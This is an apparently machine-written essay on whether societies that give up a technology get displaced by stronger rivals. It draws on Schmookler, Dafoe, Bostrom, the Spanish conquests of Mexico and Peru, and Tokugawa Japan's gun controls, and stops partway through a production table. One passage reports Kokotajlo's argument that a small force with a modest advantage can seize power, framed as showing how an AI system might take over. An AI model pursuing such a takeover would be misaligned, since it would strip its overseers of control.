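# Can technologically advanced societies avoid displacement by more advanced rivals?

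## The argument that giving up a technology invites displacement

Technological relinquishment is a society's decision to stop using a technology, or not to develop one that it could. The computer scientist Bill Joy famously argued for it in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). Joy feared technologies of the coming century that he saw no workable defense against, and he concluded that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who quotes this line in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), compiled a long list of technologies that governments and inventors delayed, dropped or never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and an early Soviet computer network.

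The usual objection to relinquishing a powerful technology is that a society that does so still has neighbours, and strong societies have often overrun weaker ones. In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), a book about power in social evolution, Andrew Bard Schmookler cites the Romans in Italy and Britain and the Europeans in North America. If the objection is sound, a society can do without a powerful technology only until it attracts the interest of a stronger society. Whether it is sound depends on what the society stands to lose and on several steps in the argument that are easily mistaken for one.

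### What a society can lose, and how it comes to go without

Displacement means losing any of four things to a stronger rival. The most serious loss is land, when the rival seizes territory and kills or expels the people on it. A society can also keep its land but lose its self-government, as a colony does. It can keep both but lose its freedom of policy, because a rival dictates some of its laws or because it must arm and industrialise to stay independent. Or it can keep all three but lose relative economic weight, which can happen even as its people grow richer.

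Schmookler imagined a group of tribes living within reach of one another, all peaceful except one. The aggressive tribe destroys one neighbour and takes its land. It subjugates another and remakes it to serve the conquerors. A third flees to a poor and inaccessible place. The last stays and defends itself successfully, but to do so it has to copy the organisation and weapons of the tribe it fears. Schmookler argued that the ways of power spread in every case.

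Schmookler's subject was the loss of human choice, so he counted a society that successfully imitated its rivals among the victims. But that society avoids displacement. It still holds its land and governs itself, though it can no longer choose to go without the technology. Schmookler also observed that wars among the industrial powers of Europe changed the culture of the defeated only a little, and that conquest is most likely to transform a society when the victor won because of a large cultural difference in the ability to generate power. A society that lost a war because it had renounced a decisive weapon would be in that position.

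A society may lack a technology through abandonment, which is a deliberate decision to stop using it or not to develop it, or through disuse, which is a decline without any decision once the need has gone. The two can look the same in the historical record, but they affect the argument differently. A society that lets its weapons rust during a long peace sacrifices little security at the time, so its survival over the following decades is weak evidence that renunciation is safe. Some of the delays that Maas lists in Verfassungsblog are neither abandonment nor disuse. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, seemingly because nobody had noticed such a simple improvement. In England, people left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In neither case did a society knowingly reject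 an advantage over its rivals.

The argument also depends on who else gives up the technology. Under unilateral restraint, one actor gives it up while its rivals remain free to continue. Under coordinated restraint, all the relevant rivals give it up together, usually under an agreement, with or without verification. Maas reports that sceptics doubt both, because a single actor would forgo too great an advantage and a group would struggle to negotiate, monitor and enforce a ban. The displacement argument applies directly to unilateral restraint, but it applies to coordinated restraint only if the agreement collapses or a rival secretly continues while the others hold back.

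### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology adds to military or economic power, and the society has no substitute that would give it most of the same power or protection.
2. Rivals will keep the technology, or acquire it, and go on using it.
3. Those rivals can reach the society and have a motive to use their advantage against it, and no protector will stop them.
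4. The society cannot take the technology up again, or otherwise catch up, before the rivals act.

Therefore the rivals will displace the society.

The argument's conclusion depends on all of its premises, including that the technology adds power. But cost and worries about risk put an end to nuclear-powered aircraft, and a state that declines to build such an aircraft gives its rivals very little advantage. The society with more advanced technology doesn't always win, either. In *No True Scotland*, on his newsletter criticalmaas, Maas points to states that fell to rivals without their technology, citing the Sea Peoples of the Bronze Age Collapse, and to peoples without central bureaucracies who prospered beside empires or outlasted them. Historians still argue over how much of that collapse the Sea Peoples caused, and Maas himself grants that farming states tended to outcompete their pastoralist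 neighbours. His warning about survivorship bias is more useful, because anyone who studies only the societies that survived will tend to credit whatever technology those societies happened to have.

The premise about rivals fails when the rivals also give up the technology. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, according to the survey in Verfassungsblog, so none of them had to fear falling behind the other two in these weapons.

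The argument assumes that rivals can reach the society, but distance may prevent this. Schmookler thought the only real escape from the pressure of other societies was to move out of their range, and he expected the growth of power to close that escape eventually. A rival that is able to invade may have nothing to gain by it, or an alliance may deter it. Even without hostile rivals, a society can lose relative economic weight because others grow faster. If the society can reverse its decision quickly enough, giving up the technology puts it at a disadvantage for some years but leaves it independent.

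The argument needs all four premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all four are true is then about 41%. The premises are probably not independent, though, because a technology that adds a lot of power also tends to extend its owners' reach, make attack more profitable and lengthen the time a society without it would need to catch up. If one premise holds for an ocean-going steam navy, the others probably do too, whereas the premises are independent for a minor improvement in metalworking.

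### Competition as the mechanism

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, argued that military and economic competition forces societies towards the technologies that make them stronger, which would explain why rivals keep a technology and press the advantage it gives them. He named this view military–economic adaptationism in 2015. It was a contribution to an old debate about technological determinism. Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had described technology almost as an independent power that humans serve. A later generation of sociologists and historians, the social constructivists, studied how particular machines were developed and found that people had made choices based on their interests and ideas.

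Dafoe accepts much of what the constructivists observed. One of their slogans was that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in February 2025 that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a technology when it appears. But if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the resulting pressure eventually reaches the others, and they either adopt the technology or lose resources to that group.

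Dafoe pictures this as selection at several levels. Two people can decide for themselves what to build today. If they want their creation to spread, they need money and materials and cannot antagonise stronger groups too much, so economic competition starts to limit them. Military competition limits them further, because through most of history even a peace of a century or two ended in conflict with a neighbour. In his thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment above both, since a society can succeed in war and trade and still exhaust the land it lives on. This top level weakens the simple version of the argument, because some technologies that bring victory in the short run may ruin the victor, and a society that declined them could outlast it.

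How much of this an observer sees depends on scale. Wars are rare in any one place and decade, so researchers who follow a single invention closely find disagreement, accident and choice, while those who compare continents over centuries find societies converging on more powerful tools. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale, and that determinist claims hold better over large stretches of time and space. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared the dispute to one among scientists who study waves. Some explain ripples by the wind and others by thrown stones, but neither group has refuted a colleague who has noticed that the water level follows the moon, even if he cannot yet explain how.

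Much of the pressure works through anticipation. A government can imagine losing a war and reform itself beforehand, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing real aeroplanes. This helps explain how competition might shape a country that has not fought for generations. It also makes the theory hard to test, as Dafoe acknowledges, because a critic can credit the same reforms to an ideology of national greatness.

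One of his examples, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes, is British electricity. Local power stations suited British ideas about local democracy, and Britain kept them until the extra cost became excessive, then moved to a national grid. Britain lost some freedom of policy but kept its land and its self-government. An account of competition that doesn't distinguish the four degrees of displacement would greatly exaggerate this loss.

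These theories are of limited use to a society deciding whether to give up a technology, because they don't specify how soon displacement would follow. Schmookler wrote that weaker ways of life may coexist with stronger ones for generations and even centuries before they are displaced. A society that gave up a technology and survived can't refute that claim, since it may still be displaced later. Dafoe likewise describes Tokugawa Japan's turn away from firearms as temporary, but by his own account it lasted roughly 200 years. That is longer than most political decisions last, and long enough to cover the lifetimes of everyone who adopted the policy and several generations of their descendants.

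### Whether someone else will develop it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), also supports the premise that rivals will have the technology. He suggested that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". In his view, decisions about research funding change the order in which capabilities arrive but not the final set, because researchers will reach a neglected capability by some indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.

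Bostrom explained how the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to obtain, however long people work on it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research elsewhere continues. The conjecture also applies only if development efforts don't cease, so a reader who accepts it but expects them to cease before the work is complete can conclude nothing from it about what humanity will obtain. People who repeat the idea tend to leave out this condition and the restriction to important basic capabilities. The EA Forum's short entry *Technological completion conjecture* keeps the condition but extends the claim to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which is much harder to defend.

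Even if the conjecture is true, it does not follow that a society that gives up a technology will lose out to whoever develops it. The conjecture doesn't specify when the technology will be developed or by whom, so the developer could be an ally, or the abstaining society itself a century later. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and use it in unexpected ways or not at all. His reasoning also doesn't involve rivals. It would apply equally to a world with a single government and no rivals, provided that research continued. The conjecture therefore leaves open whether a rival could reach the abstaining society, whether it would have a motive to displace it, and whether the society would have time to catch up.

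On the last of them, his reasoning even favors the abstainer. If general progress makes neglected technologies easy to develop, then a society that gave one up but maintained its general science and engineering should find it easier to take up again later than it was to develop originally. This does not help a society that has cut itself off from all outside knowledge. The conjecture does count against the hope that one society can keep a technology out of the world for good by abstaining.

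### How long an abstaining society has

Timing can be put in a short formula. The figures that follow are an illustration and not an estimate for any real technology.

Suppose that two societies start with equal power and one of them abandons a technology. The rival then gains on the abstainer by a share *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as powerful. Suppose also that the rival can impose its will once it is *R* times as powerful. The time available, *T*, is the point at which (1 + *g*)^*T* = *R*, which gives

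*T* = ln *R* / ln(1 + *g*).

With *R* = 3 the results are as follows.

| Rival's yearly gain (*g*) | Years until the rival is three times as powerful | Years left once it is twice as powerful |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55 | 20 |
| 5% | 23 | 8 |
| 20% | 6 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

A society can survive giving up a technology if it can notice the danger and catch up in less than *T*. A society that needs ten years to recognise the threat and twenty to rebuild an industry has 25 years to spare at 2% a year, but is about seven years too late at 5%. At 100%, *T* runs out only seven months after the rival becomes twice as powerful as the abstainer.

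The threshold *R* matters less than the pace. A sea, a mountain range, a substitute weapon or a protector all raise the superiority a rival needs. But the time taken to reach the threshold is proportional to the logarithm of *R*, so raising it from three to nine only doubles the time. That adds 55 years at a pace of 2% a year, but only 19 months at 100%.

Different losses also have different thresholds. A rival's economy is larger than the abstainer's as soon as the ratio passes one, and the rival can probably dictate a trade treaty well before it can occupy the country. If dictating a treaty took a ratio of 1.5 and conquest a ratio of three, the rival could do the first 35 years before the second if the ratio grew 2% a year, but only one year before if it grew 100% a year. In the slow case, the abstainer can treat a humiliating treaty as a warning and still have time to act.

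The formula leaves out a good deal. Power is not a single quantity, and rivals do not advance at a steady rate. A rival that sees the abstainer rearming may strike early, which shortens the time available, while a third country willing to sell weapons and machinery shortens the time needed to catch up. The abstainer can respond faster if it keeps its engineers and drawings and closely watches what its neighbours are building. A people that has never heard of the technology cannot prepare in these ways and may not notice the danger until a rival that has it arrives.

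## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

The peoples of Mexico and Peru had never heard of steel, horses or gunpowder when Spanish expeditions arrived with all three. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital a little over two years after he landed, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting. People who believe that stronger societies displace weaker ones often cite these two conquests. The conquests show what a rival can do with a large technological advantage, and what it needs besides that advantage. They don't show what happens when a society gives up a technology, because neither empire had done so.

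The Spaniards ended both empires' self-government and took land, but they did not replace the population. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015) puts the Native American population of Spanish America in the 1570s at perhaps 8 to 10 million, against some 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry. This tiny minority had replaced the old rulers and lived on the tribute and forced labour of everyone else.

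### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He had no legal authority for the expedition, and he destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. These details come from a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Kokotajlo is not a historian and worked from Wikipedia, so his figures are only a rough guide.

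On the march inland, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. His most important allies were the Tlaxcalans, who fought him before joining him. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants and stood on an island in a lake. Narrow causeways joined it to the shore, and the defenders could remove the causeways' bridges to trap an enemy inside. The emperor, Moctezuma, received the Spaniards warily. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and for some months ruled the city through him.

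Cortés saw the danger of his position and quickly built four brigantines, small armed galleys that each carried a cannon and up to 75 men. But in 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed on the coast to arrest him. He left a garrison in the city, surprised and defeated the newcomers, and took the survivors into his army. When he returned, the city was in revolt. The Aztecs destroyed the brigantines and besieged the Spaniards in the palace, where Moctezuma died during the fighting. Despite their horses, steel, guns and fresh reinforcements, Cortés and his men were driven from the city, breaking out at night with heavy losses.

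The Spaniards took refuge with the Tlaxcalans and prepared a very different campaign. According to Hoffman, Cortés built thirteen new brigantines about fifty miles from the city, where the Aztecs could not easily destroy them. His allies carried them in pieces over rough country to the lake. In the final campaign of 1521 he had 904 Europeans and some 75,000 Native Americans, or about 83 allies for every European. The brigantines defeated the Aztec canoes, protected the men on the causeways and stopped food from reaching the city. The allies fought on land and in canoes, and cut gaps in the causeways to let the brigantines through. Even so, the siege lasted three months.

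Estimates of the numbers on each side vary so widely that nobody really knows the odds. Kokotajlo gives 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors and 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. He adds that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies and took control of the whole region. Allying with the stronger power had rid these peoples of the Aztecs but had not secured their independence.

### Peru, from 1532

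Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 men and 67 horses (Subrahmanyam and Parker 2008, *Arms and the Asian*). The emperor Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother in a civil war, let the Spaniards approach because they promised they came in peace. At the meeting, they attacked his bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 men, crushed it and took him prisoner. Hoffman stresses that Pizarro had no native allies at this point. Atahualpa's ransom came to 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, but Pizarro still executed him in 1533.

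The rest of the conquest took until 1572. Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals, occupied the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, according to Kokotajlo, and an army of more than 100,000 besieged Cuzco for a year. Only 190 Spaniards defended the city, though they had help from native allies. The conquerors also fought one another, and some of them assassinated Pizarro.

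The Inca state lost its ruler in a day but did not lose the last of its independence until forty years later. That is long enough for a society to learn a good deal about its enemy's weapons. But the Spaniards held the capital and could call on Inca subjects and reinforcements from overseas, while the rebels had to build up their strength in a country they no longer controlled.

### Steel, allies and disease

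Spanish weapons mattered, though guns probably mattered less than steel. Subrahmanyam and Parker contrast the firearms and steel swords of Asia with the wooden clubs and obsidian knives that the Spaniards met in America. Hoffman thinks Pizarro's greatest advantage was the discipline of his men together with the swords and lances of his horsemen, who could scatter foot soldiers and then cut them down. Swords and lances were old weapons, common throughout Eurasia, so an Ottoman or Chinese expedition could have brought them to Mexico too.

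Hoffman nevertheless groups all this under "gunpowder technology", a term he uses for weapons, ships, fortresses, tactics, training, supply and administration. He says it has to include everything that made victory more likely. This is reasonable, because a musket is of little use without powder and training. But if technology means everything that helps an army win, the claim that technology won the war is true almost by definition. The definition is also too broad to help a society decide whether to give something up, because such a society would usually give up one kind of weapon and keep its drill, tax collectors and roads.

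Historians who play down technology point to the Spaniards' allies. In *소수의 모험가* (2010), a Korean summary of the first chapter of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall rejects as a myth the idea that a few exceptional men brought down great empires. He traces the phrase "a handful of adventurers" to the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott. The conquerors were not a professional army; a study guide from SuperSummary reports that most expeditions had around a hundred Spaniards, with Indigenous and African auxiliaries, and that Spain could not have paid to send a regular force.

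Hoffman agrees that the allies were crucial but argues, drawing on the work of the historian Ross Hassig, that they chose to fight for Cortés because they could not defeat the Aztecs by themselves. The Spaniards could open a breach in the Aztec lines, and tens of thousands of allies could then pour through it. On this view, the alliance is evidence of how powerful the Spanish weapons were.

That goes a little too far, because people may back a newcomer out of hatred for their overlord or in the hope that his king will send reinforcements. But the events of 1520 and 1521 support the main point, since the Spaniards failed to hold Tenochtitlan with a small force and their own weapons, and their allies had not taken the city without them. Restall is therefore right that a handful of Spaniards did not conquer Mexico by themselves, though their equipment may still have mattered. Peru fits an argument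 about allies less well, because Pizarro had none when he captured Atahualpa.

Smallpox is the other popular explanation. It seems to have reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, so the city faced the siege under an inexperienced ruler. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, but he could replace their dead leaders with men loyal to him. In Peru, an epidemic killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war. Many accounts call it smallpox, but Hoffman, citing the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, doubts that smallpox could have reached the Inca before Pizarro did. Enough warriors survived the epidemic for the Inca to field armies far larger than the Spanish force.

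The conquest also caused part of the population collapse that people often use to explain it. Populations normally recover after an epidemic, even one that returns. But in Mexico and Peru, people fled the fighting, and the conquerors forced men to work far from their families and took women into their own households. As a result, fewer children were born. We therefore can't use the enormous death toll over the sixteenth century to judge how weak the two empires were when the Spaniards attacked.

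Political structure may have mattered as much as any of this. Both empires were centralised, so Cortés and Pizarro could each seize the ruler and issue orders through him. The Europeans had much more trouble with less hierarchical peoples such as the nomads of the North American plains, who adopted some European technology and fought a successful guerrilla war into the nineteenth century. The Aztecs and the Inca fell about three hundred years earlier, although they were more advanced than the nomads by most measures.

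### Whether a modest advantage is enough

Kokotajlo drew a general lesson from the two conquests and from the campaigns of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean. He argued that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world even if it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, knows little about the place it invades and is busy with its own quarrels. Its technology and its diplomatic and strategic skill must be better than its enemies', but "not that much better". He wanted to show that an AI system might seize power without godlike technology, but the historical claim can be judged separately.

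In 1506, Albuquerque helped devise a plan to capture the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and control its trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. At Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, the defenders outnumbered his men nearly twenty to one. The Portuguese landed, turned back war elephants with their pikes, captured the port and built a fortress.

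Kokotajlo thinks that equipment alone can't explain such victories. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He suggests that they would have lacked experience of conquest. The Spaniards had already taken the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for decades, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done to Moctezuma. A thought experiment can't prove that this experience mattered, but Hoffman's findings are consistent with the idea: more than half of Pizarro's men had probably fought Native Americans before, while Atahualpa had no comparable experience of Spaniards.

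Readers of the essay objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that Cortés had advanced far before smallpox arrived. He added that the epidemic struck both Cortés's allies and the Aztecs, and that the final battle was still intense. He thought that if disease helped, it did so by spreading chaos that the invaders could exploit. He was willing to add to the lesson that a moderate advantage is enough only when combined with general disruption.

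His point about timing hardly shows that Cortés could have won without smallpox. Cortés took the emperor hostage before the epidemic, but he then lost the city and won only after smallpox had struck. By then he had also gained thirteen ships and a far larger alliance, so the sequence doesn't prove that the epidemic was decisive either. Comparing troop numbers doesn't settle the question, because an epidemic can weaken a state by much more than the share of its people who die. If one had halved Atahualpa's bodyguard, 168 Spaniards would still have faced at least 2,500 men, but an epidemic can also kill commanders, ruin harvests and set heirs against each other.

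A more serious problem is that none of the three cases combines a modest advantage with a huge conquest. The Spanish made huge conquests in Mexico and Peru, but they also had a huge advantage, since they fought on horseback with steel weapons against foot soldiers with obsidian blades. Albuquerque had a modest advantage in the Indian Ocean and captured ports. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Albuquerque never tried to conquer whole empires and treats this as a difference in aims, but a thousand men probably also had less chance of conquering an empire there.

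Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, because he says the conquistadors had few failures. Some of those failures were important, though. Hoffman mentions that the Spanish and Portuguese failed to conquer the Angolan kingdom of Ndongo, and that tropical diseases kept most Europeans out of Africa until the nineteenth century.

### Guests of stronger states

Europeans of this period could not conquer anyone in most of Asia and Africa. J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the innovations that changed warfare within Europe were absent from its overseas expeditions. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to the Europeans' skill in winning local allies and, above all, to their deference to powerful non-Western states. His book *Empires of the Weak* makes the same case at length. According to Times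 Higher Education's review of the book, European trading rights largely depended on the goodwill of local powers such as the Mughals in India and the Chinese empire.

This affects how to interpret Hoffman's most striking statistic, that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land by 1800. The figure includes Europe itself, which accounts for 8%, and former colonies in the Americas. It is weak evidence of how Europeans fared against strong states with guns of their own. Although Subrahmanyam and Parker believe that a military revolution helped Europe expand, they make much the same distinction as Sharman. A slight military advantage was decisive against "technologically isolated societies", they write, but 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal empire.

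At sea, the Portuguese sometimes used force instead of deferring. Their ships bombarded cities, defeated larger fleets and made merchants who had traded freely pay for protection. Their fortresses were almost impregnable as long as ships could supply them, and in 1568 the one at Malacca withstood a force ten times as large as its garrison and allies combined. Malacca lost its self-government, while the great land empires kept their territory and independence. The same Europeans, with much the same weapons, thus displaced some societies far more than others, depending on whom they met and where.

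Asian states also caught up. In 1519, the year Cortés landed, the Central Asian prince Babur attacked Bajaur, in what is now Pakistan. His opponents had reportedly never seen matchlock guns and made obscene gestures at the noise. By the end of the day the guns had killed eight to ten of them, and nobody dared to raise his head. Babur used guns again in 1526 to help defeat the Sultan of Delhi and took his kingdom. But within about a decade firearms were common in the armies of northern India, and Afghan rivals who also had them drove Babur's son into exile.

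The Indian rulers could do this because specialists could reach them by the same routes as the technology. Babur had a gunner who was probably a former Ottoman subject, and his successors kept recruiting specialists from Central and West Asia. A ruler in Iran had hired Ottoman and Mamluk experts in the same way in the 1480s. The Aztecs had about two years to respond and no foreign power from which to hire a gunsmith. Northern India is the more hopeful comparison for a society that has merely given up firearms, but it applies only if that society keeps its foreign contacts and a foreign supplier is willing to help.

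### Why Europe's lead kept growing

By the late seventeenth century, according to Hoffman, China, Japan and the Ottoman empire had fallen behind western Europe in military technology and tactics. Yet the Chinese invented gunpowder, and their infantry used volley fire, in which ranks of soldiers take turns to shoot and reload, some two centuries before Europeans did. Something must have made Europeans improve gunpowder weapons faster and for longer.

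Hoffman considers the usual answer, competition, incomplete. Competition is also the mechanism behind Dafoe's theory. European farmers sold in highly competitive markets, yet their productivity hardly grew. Eighteenth-century India had constant warfare and rulers who quickly adopted new weapons, but most of the innovations came from the West. Hoffman proposes that Europe's rulers were competing in what economists call a tournament, in which contestants make enormous efforts for the chance of a prize. For a king, the prize might be territory, money, glory or the defence of the faith. Armies and navies improved their weapons by learning from their mistakes in war, so heavier fighting brought faster improvement.

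A version with two rulers shows what the argument requires. They compete for a prize worth *P*. Each must pay a fixed cost *b* to enter the war, for example to set up an army and a tax system. Ruler 1 then chooses an amount of military effort *z*₁ at a cost of *c*₁ per unit, and ruler 2 chooses *z*₂ at the higher cost *c*₂. These costs include the political trouble of raising taxes and men. Ruler 1's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂), so his expected gain is

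*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*,

and ruler 2's has the same form. If each makes the best reply to the other, their efforts are in inverse proportion to their costs. The total effort is *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), and ruler 2 wins with probability *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). After paying for his effort he can expect to keep *P* times the square of that probability, less *b*. He has no reason to fight if the result is negative, so both rulers go to war only if

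*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)².

Suppose, with invented figures, that the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10.

| Unit costs of the two rulers | Smallest prize for which both fight | Ruler 2's expected gain if he fights | Total military effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40 | 15 | 50 |
| 5 and 5 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 160 | −3.75 | 0, because ruler 2 stays out |

Two rulers with equal costs fight, because each requires a prize of at least 40 and the prize is 100. A ruler with three times his rival's costs would need a prize of 160, so he stays out. His rival then takes the prize unopposed and has no reason to spend on war, so the contest that improves weapons stops. With these figures, the ruler with higher costs stays out once they exceed about 2.2 times his rival's.

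Whether two rulers fight depends on the ratio of their costs, but how much effort they put into fighting depends on how high those costs are. Two rulers who both find it hard to raise money will fight as readily as two who find it easy, but will learn much less from it. This would explain how India could be constantly at war without leading in military technology. It also fits the evidence on taxes. An EH.net review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* accepts that European rulers collected much more revenue per head than rulers elsewhere and spent it on war, although the figures for China and other states are sporadic.

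The model is too simple to date the rise or fall of any country, and a ruler's political costs are hard to measure except by how much he raised. But it shows a danger that is easy to overlook from inside a peaceful country. A ruler who is too strong for anyone to challenge, as in Japan after its long civil wars ended around 1600, can safely spend less on weapons as long as his only possible enemies are those he has already intimidated. Meanwhile, rulers in a separate tournament on the other side of the world may still be fighting and improving their guns. They become a threat once their ships can reach him in strength, as British ships could reach China by the Opium War of 1839–1842.

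## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan after 1600 is the most commonly cited example of a society giving up a powerful weapon. The claim comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin wrote that the Japanese mastered firearms in the sixteenth century and then returned to the sword for more than two hundred years. An American squadron arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports, but no foreign power colonised the country, and Japan defeated Russia in 1905. If Perrin was right, a society can abandon a decisive weapon for two centuries, take it up again under pressure and keep its independence.

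Most historians of Japan think he was wrong about Japan abandoning firearms. Their evidence changes the lesson of the case, because a country with old guns is in a different position from a country with none.

### Perrin's story and its appeal

The first half of the story, Japan's rapid adoption of guns, is sound. By the usual account, Portuguese traders brought matchlocks, guns fired by a smouldering cord, to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, and within about two years smiths were making copies in several places, including the port of Sakai and the village of Kunitomo. They also improved the design. Kirkus Reviews (1979), summarising Perrin, mentioned a waterproof cover that let a matchlock fire in the rain, and judged that Japanese weaponry was arguably ahead of Europe's by 1575. That year the warlord Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners to defeat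 mounted warriors at Nagashino. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, puts the number of gunners at 3,000, while other accounts put it at 10,000. By the 1590s, when Japan invaded Korea, about three in ten of its soldiers carried guns.

According to Perrin, the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637, when the last large rebellion of the period began. He attributed much of this change to the warriors' love of swordsmanship. The Kirkus reviewer called it "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock" and was struck that guns had disappeared slowly, without any official ban, so even Perrin's account includes no single decision to abolish them.

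Tamara Enomoto, a researcher on arms control, suggests in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) that in the 1970s this story fascinated people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Campaigners for gun control then cited it to show that strict laws can work when a culture supports them. Their opponents cited it too, arguing that only a dictatorship could have disarmed the Japanese. Scholars of international relations, some of them Japanese, took the story from Perrin without checking the archives. MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) published a reading sheet with questions for students about how Japan had turned back "the tide of progress on the gun" and what others could learn from it.

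The newsletter essay *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* explains why Tokugawa Japan attracts people who think about nuclear disarmament. Most countries that restrict guns do so in a world full of them. Japan had cut itself off so thoroughly that its warring houses were almost a world of their own, and disarming them was a little like disarming all the great powers at once.

### How the shogunate controlled guns

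Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of the civil wars in 1600. The shogunate he founded, a government headed by a hereditary military ruler called the shogun, lasted until 1868. It ruled over more than two hundred domains, each with its own lord and warriors. Some of the strongest, such as Satsuma and Chōshū in the west, had fought against Ieyasu. Guns held by such lords were the ones most likely to bring down his successors' government.

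In 1607 the shogunate ordered makers of guns and gunpowder to work at Nagahama, the district around Kunitomo, and to clear every order with the government in Edo, now Tokyo. It forbade them to travel to other provinces or share their methods. A Commissioner of Guns approved almost no orders except the shogun's own, according to *Putting the genie back in the barrel*. The shogunate paid the smiths whether or not they made anything, to give them less reason to sell guns secretly, but the pay was poor and many took up sword-making.

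The monopoly was incomplete from the start. Dozens of gunsmiths stayed in business in Sakai throughout the century. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry, the lord of Sendai, a rich northern domain, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then set up a hidden gun works that operated into the nineteenth century.

Other measures made it harder for a lord to arm himself. The government limited the building of ocean-going ships, expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined Dutch traders to an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. It had other reasons, including fear of Christianity, but these measures closed the main routes by which a lord could import weapons. Lords had to spend regular periods in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the roads searched for guns entering the city and for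 women leaving it.

Separate rules applied to villagers. Edicts of 1657 and 1661 for the region around Edo limited guns to hunters and to farmers who needed to scare animals off their crops. In the 1680s the shogun Tsunayoshi extended this policy to the whole country. His officials registered some guns and confiscated others.

The historian Yutaka Yabuta has studied the papers of the Inoue family, gunsmiths in Sakai whose workshop and some 20,000 documents survive. His *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (2023) describes how closely officials watched the trade. An agreement of 1696 required the smiths to immediately report any order for a gun that fired a ball of about 38 grams or more, and to report orders for smaller guns every month. In 1743 the shogunate's governor of Osaka Castle heard that two Sakai smiths had taken an order for 800 new guns, and had them summoned and questioned. In fact, a lord had sent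 them 250 old guns for repair. After that, the smiths had to submit a written statement for any order of fifty or more guns.

### What the gunsmiths produced

Gun output fell steeply, though some of the figures cited for it are unreliable. *Putting the genie back in the barrel* reports that in 1673 the government had a standing order at Nagahama for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, later reduced to 35 and 250. That is an average of about 190 guns a year, falling to about 140. Other accounts treat nearly the same numbers as totals for whole periods, 387 guns between 1625 and 1673 and 284 between 1706 and 1714. That would mean Nagahama's output rose from about eight guns a year to more than thirty, so the figures make better sense as regular orders. They also exclude any guns the smiths made for other buyers.

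The record for Sakai is fuller, although some of its figures count guns made and others count orders.

| Years | Sakai's gun trade |
|---|---|
| 1620s | about 290 guns a year |
| 1653 | 3,883 guns |
| 1657 | 2,483 guns |
| 1690s | fewer than 500 orders a year, including repairs |
| 1861–1863 | more than 1,500 orders |

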